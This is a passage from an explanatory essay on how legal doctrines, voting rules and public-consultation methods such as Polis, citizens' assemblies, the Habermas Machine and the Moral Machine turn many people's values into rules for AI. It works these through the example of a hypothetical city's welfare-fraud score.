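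That still leaves open who decides which outlooks are reasonable and where firm rules should give way to local choice. Lawyers have had to answer these questions in practice for decades.

### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It allows each state a margin of appreciation, which is some freedom to decide how to balance a right against other public aims. The best-known early case concerned Richard Handyside, a British publisher convicted over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which was written for schoolchildren and had a chapter on sex. The book circulated freely in several other European countries. In 1976 the Court found that the conviction did not violate his right to free speech. It reasoned that Europe had no uniform idea of morals and that national authorities knew their own societies better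 than international judges did.

The margin shrinks when an important part of someone's private life is at stake or when most member states already agree. Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Belfast, challenged a law that made sex between men a crime. The judges accepted that many people in Northern Ireland sincerely supported the law, but in 1981 they ruled for Dudgeon, partly because most other member states no longer treated such acts as crimes.

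This method could fail for new technology, because there may be no settled practice to compare. The Court dealt with this problem in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the DNA of people never convicted of a crime. It held that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears a special responsibility to strike the right balance. In 2020 a court in The Hague relied on that reasoning when it struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. The judges found the system too opaque for anyone to check how it worked.

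Under this device, national authorities' values prevail unless European states share a view, in which case that view prevails as the judges interpret it. Averley's values count only as far as its national law allows. Critics object that a minority's rights should not depend on how majorities in other countries treat similar people. Dudgeon benefited from that comparison, but someone who complained twenty years earlier might have lost. For Averley's fraud score, the judges would probably ask whether the city had a good reason to collect the data and whether applicants could challenge the result, but they would be unlikely to choose the cut-off.

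### Subsidiarity and the EU's AI Act

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of government should act only when lower levels cannot do the job well enough. The European Union's treaties apply it wherever the Union shares power with its members, and they mention regional and local as well as national government. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. If enough of them do, the European Commission must reconsider the draft, but it can keep it. The EU's Court of Justice has been very reluctant to overturn laws for breaching subsidiarity.

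The principle only determines who makes a decision. It would favour letting Averley decide how to run its appeal office, and letting a larger body set common tests for software sold in thirty countries. But the Union's institutions first judge whether the Union needs to act, so in a close case their view is likely to prevail over a city's.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several practices, including systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and some kinds of social scoring. Social scoring is banned if, for example, it draws on people's behaviour over time and leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. If Averley were in the EU and used a child's school record to decide which families to investigate for fraud, it might well break this rule, even if the practice were popular.

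The Act sets a true minimum for police use of live facial recognition in public places. It bans this use with a few exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped person. Each country decides whether to allow those exceptions and may pass stricter laws. Countries may also give workers more protection than the Act does.

Elsewhere the Act limits what countries can add. According to its opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A national parliament might therefore be barred from setting a tougher accuracy test for every fraud score on sale. A shared rule of this kind sets a maximum as well as a minimum, which gives companies a single market. It encodes the values of the majority that passed the Act in Brussels and Strasbourg and, where the wording is loose, those of the people who write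 the technical standards. The Act does not, however, oblige Averley's council to buy a fraud score.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state or local one, which is known as pre-emption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. It has set neither for AI in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter opposing an attempt to revive the moratorium in the annual defence bill.

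The Trump administration has since tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated November 29, describes three steps. In December 2025, an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws.

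ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In May, however, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but if they did, the administration's values prevailed in Colorado without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

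The bills in Congress have grown narrower. A June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar state laws on the development of AI but not on its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from July, the Act would stop states and cities from imposing their own new duties on developers in these areas to address catastrophic risks. They could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

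That division is sensible, because catastrophic risks cross state borders, while a city's welfare score mostly affects people who apply there. In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, another Democrat, defended the bill because it would replace fifty different sets of state rules with uniform standards. The majority in Congress would overrule a state that wanted tougher audits.

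In November Trahan called for a floor instead, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a law is "more protective". If a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law, a judge would have to decide whether that protects people more or less. With a floor, states could follow their own values if they wanted more protection than Congress did, but would have to accept Congress's if they wanted less.

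Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would still have to survive a presidential veto.

If Averley were an American city, the FRONTIER Act, as summarised in July, would leave it free to decide whether to buy the fraud score, where to set the cut-off and how to hear appeals. Its state could be a bigger obstacle, because American cities get their powers from their states, and a state legislature can usually overrule a city ordinance even when federal law does not.

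## How many people's values are turned into one rule

If its state and country leave Averley free to decide about the fraud score, the council still has to turn thousands of residents' judgements into one ordinance. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to three options. It could ban the score (A), require an official to check each case before anyone visits a household (B), or let the score choose households freely (C). A hundred residents have these preferences:

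- 40 want the ban most, then the human check, then free use (A-B-C).
- 35 want free use most, then the human check, then the ban (C-B-A).
- 25 want the human check most, then free use, then the ban (B-C-A).

Even if nobody changes their mind, the group can end up with any of the three options, depending on how the city asks the question and counts the answers.

### Opinion polls

A pollster asks a random sample of a population the same question and reports the share who gave each answer. With a sample of 1,000, that share will usually be within about three percentage points of what the whole population would have answered. This margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. If claimants are a fifth of the city but a tenth of the sample, the pollster will normally count each claimant's answer about double, which assumes that the claimants who answered think like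 those who didn't. The margin for those 100 claimants alone is about ten points, so a poll that is accurate for the whole city can still be imprecise about the people investigators would visit.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that polls usually cover only a few judgements, leave no room for discussion and can be sensitive to wording. In Averley, the result would also depend on which options the poll offered. Of the 100 residents, 60 would pick free use over a ban, and 65 would pick a human check over free use. If the poll asked for a favourite among all three, the largest group would name the ban. A newspaper could accurately report any of these results as what the city prefers.

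### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose between imaginary policies whose features vary at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of each feature. The Moral Machine worked this way. Researchers often analyse the answers with a logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each feature has a weight, and the value of an option, V, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The chance that someone chooses option *i* out of *n* options is

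exp(V*ᵢ*) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V*ₙ*)).

A computer then searches for the weights that best fit the choices people made. Suppose that in Averley the weights are 0.02 for each fraud found and -0.003 for each honest household investigated. The low cut-off finds 150 frauds and sends investigators to 850 honest households, so its V is 0.45. The high cut-off finds 90 frauds and sends investigators to 210 honest households, so its V is 1.17. Since exp(0.45) is 1.57 and exp(1.17) is 3.22, the model predicts that 67% of residents would choose the high cut-off (3.22 divided by the sum of 1.57 and 3.22).

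The weights also imply that, on average, these residents would accept up to 6.7 investigations of honest households for each extra fraud found, but moving to the low cut-off would add nearly eleven. The council could use the 6.7 figure to judge a cut-off that nobody in the survey had seen, which it could not do with an ordinary poll.

This model assumes that people will trade any feature against any other, so it treats a resident who refuses any such trade as someone with a strong preference. Features the researchers left out get no weight. Averaging can also hide conflict, because if half the city wants officials to consider nationality and the other half objects just as strongly, the estimated weight will be close to zero, as though nobody cared. More complex models let the weights differ between people, but then the council has to decide whose to use.

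The basic formula also handles similar options badly. If the researchers added an exact copy of the high cut-off under another name, the model would predict that the low cut-off's share falls from 33% to 20%, even though its supporters would have no reason to switch.

### Ranked votes

Residents could instead rank the three options, and the city would need a rule for counting the ballots. Four common rules give three different winners between them:

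| Method | What it counts | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices only | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A (ban) |
| Runoff | First choices, then a contest between the top two | C 60, A 40 | C (free use) |
| Pairwise comparison | Each pair of options separately | B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 | B (human check) |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B (human check) |

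Plurality counts only first choices, so the ban wins although 60 residents rank it last. The runoff eliminates the human check first, although a majority prefers it to either of the other options. Pairwise comparison uses the whole ranking but ignores how strongly each person prefers one option to another. The Borda count gives weight to strength of preference, but it assumes that every step down the ballot is equally large.

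The result of a Borda count also depends on which losing options are on the ballot. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, free use of the same software from a more expensive supplier, and everyone ranks it just below ordinary free use. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, free use now gets 195 points and the human check 190. A councillor who wanted free use could therefore win by proposing an option that nobody ranks first.

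The runoff gives some residents a reason to misreport their views. If 11 of the ban's supporters put the human check first, the first count becomes 36 for the human check, 35 for free use and 29 for the ban. The ban drops out, and the human check beats free use by 65 to 35. All 40 supporters of the ban prefer that to the result of honest voting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that misreporting can benefit a voter under any voting rule in which three or more options could win, unless the rule relies on chance or lets one person decide.

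For an ordinance that binds everyone, the human check has the best claim here because a majority prefers it to each alternative. But there may be no option that beats every other. Suppose 34 residents rank the options A-B-C, 33 rank them B-C-A and 33 rank them C-A-B. People in the last group might like free use but think a human check would cost more than it was worth. Then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

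Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such method can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
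- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Majority comparison fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the second condition, because the more expensive supplier changed the order of two other options.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets the conditions for *every* possible set of rankings. It does not show that voting is arbitrary or that there is no such thing as the will of the people, as is sometimes thought. Many sets of rankings cause no trouble. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Averley's options run from strict to loose, and the cycle appeared only when 33 residents ranked the middle option last, which nobody does in the original example.

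The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a method that compares the strength of people's preferences can avoid its result. It gives no reason to prefer experts to the public, since a committee of experts voting on three options can produce the same cycles.

### Polis

Polis, an open-source platform, lets participants write the options themselves, whereas in the previous methods somebody else writes them. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, people submit statements of fewer than 140 characters, which the software shows to other participants in a partly random order. Each participant can agree, disagree or pass. The software then fills in missing votes with averages, places people who vote alike close together on a map, and divides them into a few opinion groups.

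Polis ranks statements by what it calls group-informed consensus. For each group, it takes the number who agreed plus one, and divides it by the number who voted plus two. It then multiplies the results:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agree) / (2 + voters).

The added one and two give a group a neutral score of one half if none of its members has voted. The multiplication matters more, because a low figure in any group, however small, can stop a statement from scoring well. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the aim is to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

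Suppose Averley's participants form one group of 80 and another of 20. One statement has the support of 72 people in the large group and 4 in the small one, so Polis scores it 73/82 × 5/22, or about 0.20. A second statement has the support of 52 people in the large group and 13 in the small one, and scores 53/82 × 14/22, or about 0.41. A plain vote would choose the first statement by 76 to 65, but Polis favours the second, which most people in each group support.

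*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a given number of supporters, the score is highest when each group supplies as nearly as possible the same number of them, rather than the same share. If 45 people in the large group and all 20 in the small one backed a statement, it would also have 65 supporters but would score 0.54. That may be more weight than a council wants to give a small group. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it would favour a statement with 65% approval in both groups.

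Any such score depends on how the software draws the groups. Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election on which people could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The method ranked the centrist François Bayrou eleventh out of twelve, although 47% approved of him and he had support across the political spectrum. The method was also unstable when many votes were missing, as is usual on Polis, where participants typically vote on about 15% of the statements they could. In simulations, the ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete votes. Blair and colleagues suggest treating each statement's supporters and opponents as two groups and averaging over all the statements, which proved much more stable.

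Polis doesn't record people's reasons or make them face a trade-off. Averley's residents could agree by large majorities that the city should catch more fraud and that it should trouble fewer honest families. The city can't do both with the software on offer, so the council would still have to set the cut-off.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to work through trade-offs. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, so the members match the population in age, sex, education and district. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question in small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them.

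The second lottery can correct for age or education, but everyone on the panel will still have agreed to give up several weekends. The assembly also needs a voting rule at the end, so Averley's problem with three options could return. Discussion may make cycles less likely if it helps members agree on what the dispute is about. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) found some evidence for this in deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample before and after it meets and report how opinions changed.

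James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, describes a trilemma between counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. A referendum includes everyone and counts them equally, but doesn't require anyone to study the question. A city assembly of 100 residents can count people equally and have them think carefully, but it leaves out almost everyone in the city.

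Wide consultation that goes into technical detail can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States changed the way it allocates kidneys for transplant. Critics of the old system asked whether it was unfair to elderly people and whether it took enough account of medical urgency. Rounds of public consultation with patients, doctors and others produced a new formula that weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years, and Averley's software would be long out of date by then.

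### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to speed up deliberation by having language models draft the text that a group might agree on. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. A typical round took about 15 minutes:

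1. Five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked a winner from the predictions. The system did this several times to produce a shortlist.
3. The participants ranked the shortlist themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
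4. Each participant wrote a criticism of the winning statement. The system drafted new versions in response, and the group voted again.
5. The participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares options in pairs and resolves any cycles. Exact copies of an option do not affect its result, so nobody could manipulate it by adding copies, which worked on the Borda count.

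In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as a human mediator and wrote a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs with some training and a promised bonus, so professionals might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals about two thirds of the time.

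The process also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement. But group members also moved towards each other when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

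To find out whose views went into the statements, the researchers turned each text into numbers that represented its position on the question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms increased their influence. Participants' views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

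Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system cannot check facts. If Averley's residents all misunderstood the accuracy figure, the system could produce a clear and popular statement that repeats their mistake.

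Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They argue that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, is unsuited to finding common ground because a slim majority can override everyone else. In their hypothetical example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Tessler and colleagues' figures on minority influence are averages, so they cannot rule this out for a particular group.

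Chooi and colleagues would use the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a draft if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the drafts. Suppose the system writes ten drafts for Averley, one of which would send investigators to the immigrant district first. If 70 of the 100 residents rank that draft top, it wins under the Schulze method. Under the veto core, the other 30 can block it if they all rank it last, because they then prefer nine of the ten drafts, or 90%. A group of eight could not, because it would need to prefer more than 92% of the drafts.

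This protection depends on who writes the drafts, though it doesn't require a court or a panel of ethicists. If half the drafts targeted the immigrant district in slightly different ways, the minority could no longer block them all. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

A machine built to win approval might also do it by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They treated a text as ambiguous if people would disagree about what it permits in particular cases, and used language models to stand in for the people. They found no stable tendency for vaguer statements to win support from both sides in four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the vaguer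 ones got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, and won over few opponents. The result is tentative, because the simulated readers only moderately matched human ones in the one subject where the researchers compared them. It still gives Averley a reason to show residents the actual cut-off rather than a phrase like "proportionate use".

Some proposals would go further than the Habermas Machine and have language models deliberate in place of people. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) tested groups of five models in 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models matched human members in politeness and in how well they gave reasons, but they began with about a third of the variety of views. Their views also moved further apart during discussion, whereas those of human members usually converge. Telling the models to play different characters did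 not reproduce the human pattern. A council that used such a group to represent its residents would miss most of their disagreement.

### vTaiwan's Recursive Public

Several organisations have used these methods on rules for AI. In 2023 vTaiwan, a civic group whose consultations have fed into Taiwanese law, ran a trial with the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute. OpenAI funded the trial, one of ten under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of participants: 528 people from around the world, 327 young people from many countries and 212 people in Taiwan. The first group used Polis to say what mattered in governing AI. The other two discussed whether AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should vary from place to place.

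| Group and subject | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International: general priorities | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Youth: universal or local values | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan: universal or local values | 75 | 43 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree on broad questions about AI but may disagree on narrower ones. The figures are consistent with this, but different people answered the two kinds of question, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Many of the popular general statements also required very little of anyone. One called for educating people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI, and 77 people supported it while 3 opposed it.

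The young people's votes on particular statements are more informative. They agreed, by 144 to 106, that tools like ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in their answers in very religious countries. But they voted 207 to 55 against different answers on women's rights in different countries, and 195 to 74 against having ChatGPT follow national laws that do not respect human rights. Many of them seem to have wanted answers to vary by country as long as they respected a minimum of rights, which is roughly what supporters of a shared minimum defend.

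These participants were not a representative sample of any public. The international group joined through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. About half worked in or around AI, half were British, and nearly two thirds were men. vTaiwan's process usually ends with a decision by government or parliament, but this one ended with a report to OpenAI. About 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face. Most of them agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they could not agree on who should.

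### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them through Polis. According to *C3AI*, the researchers then selected statements by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) credit four people from the two organisations with rewriting the public's statements into the principles the model learned from.

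The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on balanced information and access for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well on standard tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution. Worse test performance is therefore not a reason to leave the public out, but the similar scores are weak evidence that the public's values made much difference. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone.

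Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this experiment to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released in 2024. The company's own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller study, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. All of them had to be able to read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec.

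To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which it acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

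Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. The reviewers had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political message in a single chat may not have thought about a company sending millions of them. But nobody raised this problem with the participants, who might have changed their answers, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

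### Companies that commission their own oversight

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext welcomes these experiments but doubts that they amount to democratic control. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that the companies set the agenda, leave key questions off it and are not bound by the public's advice. She also argues that the processes fall short of established standards because they use narrow samples and take place only online. She asks whether a process can provide real oversight if the organisation it is meant to govern commissioned it, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

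Chwalisz's organization, DemocracyNext, promotes citizens' assemblies, so it has an interest in the answer, but the evidence largely supports her. OpenAI asked people how a chatbot should answer, but not whether to release it or how fast to develop the next one. Devine and colleagues, whose project OpenAI funded, also concluded that future deliberations need a clear connection to decisions. OpenAI warns that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

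Somebody has to decide how a chatbot behaves by default, and asking 1,000 people is better than asking only employees. OpenAI also published its data, so outsiders can look for patterns the company missed. These are good reasons to use public input to improve a product, but a regulator that accepted it as a substitute for rules would let the company choose both the questions and which answers to act on.

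Averley would face the same problem if the software firm offered to survey residents about the fraud score. The firm might ask honest questions about how fast payments should be but never ask whether the city should use the score at all. The council could accept the firm's money for a consultation and still have an independent body choose the questions, the sample and the voting rule. The council could also promise beforehand to respond publicly to every recommendation and explain any it rejects.

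## Whether values differ more between places or within them

If Averley's council ran its own consultation, it would learn what residents think about the fraud score, but not whether they think differently from people elsewhere. Supporters of local rules often assume that they do. If residents disagree with each other about as much as people around the world do, the council would have to choose between their views whether it appealed to "local values" or "human values". "Local values" sounds more definite because people in one city share a history and institutions, but it would be no better a guide to what the ordinance should say.

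### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Suppose four people in Averley and four in the next town rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is to keep investigators away from honest households. Those in Averley answer 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. Those in the next town answer 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 7. The average of all eight is 6.

Statisticians measure the total variation by squaring each person's distance from 6 and adding up the results, which gives 48. To find the variation between the towns, they replace each person's answer with the town's average. Everyone is then one point away from 6, so the sum is 8. The other 40 is variation within the towns, so only a sixth of the total is between them. If each Averley resident is paired with each resident of the other town, the Averley resident has the same score or a higher one in 6 of the 16 pairs.

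If everyone in Averley had answered 5 and everyone in the next town 7, all the disagreement would lie between the towns. The towns could also average 5 and 7 if residents within each town disagreed, so readers can't tell from the averages alone which is the case.

Majorities in two towns can want different rules even when nearly all the disagreement is within each town. Suppose the towns are equally large, and 54% of people in one want an official to check every case, compared with 46% in the other. Less than 1% of the variation in opinion lies between the towns, yet majority votes would produce opposite rules. Separate rules would give 54% of people what they want, only slightly more than the 50% satisfied by a single rule. If the towns instead split 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, 36% of the variation would lie between them, and separate rules would satisfy 80% of people.

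### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars, is the largest attempt to compare moral preferences about AI across the world. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. They launched the site in June 2016 and later offered it in ten languages. Each dilemma showed a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and visitors chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. A session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine features:

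- whether the potential victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age, sex, physical fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether saving them required the car to swerve.

The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, which implies that participants saved the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas between young and old.

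Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated each country's average on each of the nine preferences, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar averages, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was weak in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where people also strongly preferred to save women. People in all three clusters gave similar weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

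Some of the national differences correlate with other differences between the countries. People in countries that were more similar to the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries, tended to give answers more like Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). People in more economically unequal countries showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters. Awad and colleagues regard such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable even though the participants were volunteers.

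The clusters are reasonable evidence that national averages differ, but they cannot show whether people differ more between countries or within them, because the analysis used only a single set of averages for each country. The researchers also rescaled the nine preferences so that countries varied equally on each. This stops one preference from dominating the grouping, but it makes a preference on which countries barely differ look as divisive as one on which they differ greatly.

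The sample could hide national differences, because keen internet users in Pakistan and Canada may be more alike than the two countries' general populations are. It could also create differences that do not exist, because volunteers in a poor country may be less typical of its population than volunteers in a rich one. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

People in the same country could still disagree with one another even though characteristics such as age, income and religion hardly affected their answers. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalyses the responses of 51,122 users who answered all 13 dilemmas, counting how often each user followed principles drawn from different moral theories. Profiles like these could help measure disagreement within a country, although 13 answers give limited evidence of whether a user held a firm principle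 or answered hastily.

### An option to treat everyone equally

The Moral Machine dilemmas gave visitors no way to say that cars should ignore people's sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this had affected the results by putting simpler versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to pick a side, and the rest could also say that cars should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% of people given that option also wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

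In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Someone could equally describe the third as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, and support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex.

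The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each preference, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where users still leaned towards saving the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user set it. Together, the results are good evidence that most people do not want cars to consider sex or status, but it remains unclear what people want cars to do about age.

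This also affects the comparison between countries. If most Latin Americans would also prefer cars to ignore sex, their strong preference for saving women shows only what they choose when forced to. Bigman and Gray did not test whether Latin Americans would prefer this, because they surveyed only Americans and Britons. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven further studies modelled on the Moral Machine, but their participants came from the United States and Denmark.

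*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using the Moral Machine data as a benchmark for whether a car's software acts morally, since Awad had described the data's original purpose as purely descriptive. A national benchmark would have the further problem of counting the minority's answers as errors if people in the country disagreed.

### Eleven principles in four countries

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues tested the principles that appear in official documents in a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined being a patient, a loan applicant or a student, and chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system came with four of the eleven principles from the 2019 review of AI guidelines, each described in a few plain phrases. One of the phrases for privacy, for example,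 was that users' data would be secure.

Privacy had the largest weight overall, at 0.226, followed by fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. Solidarity came last, and the researchers set its weight at zero as the point of comparison. If one system offered privacy and another offered solidarity, and they were otherwise the same, the logit formula predicts that the share choosing privacy would be

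exp(0.226) / (exp(0.226) + exp(0)) = 56%.

The other 44% would choose solidarity, so even the most and least popular principles were not very far apart.

In China, privacy had a weight of 0.076 and came fifth, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust. The country weights predict that 52% of people in China would choose privacy over solidarity, compared with 56% in Germany and 60% in Australia. A council in China that copied an Australian list would therefore get the order wrong, but it would not impose a value that nearly everyone there rejected.

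The weight on avoiding harm also varied with the kind of system. It was 0.24 higher for medical systems than for loan systems, compared with a gap of 0.32 between Australia and China. Averley might therefore need different priorities for its clinics and its welfare office, even if its residents agreed with each other.

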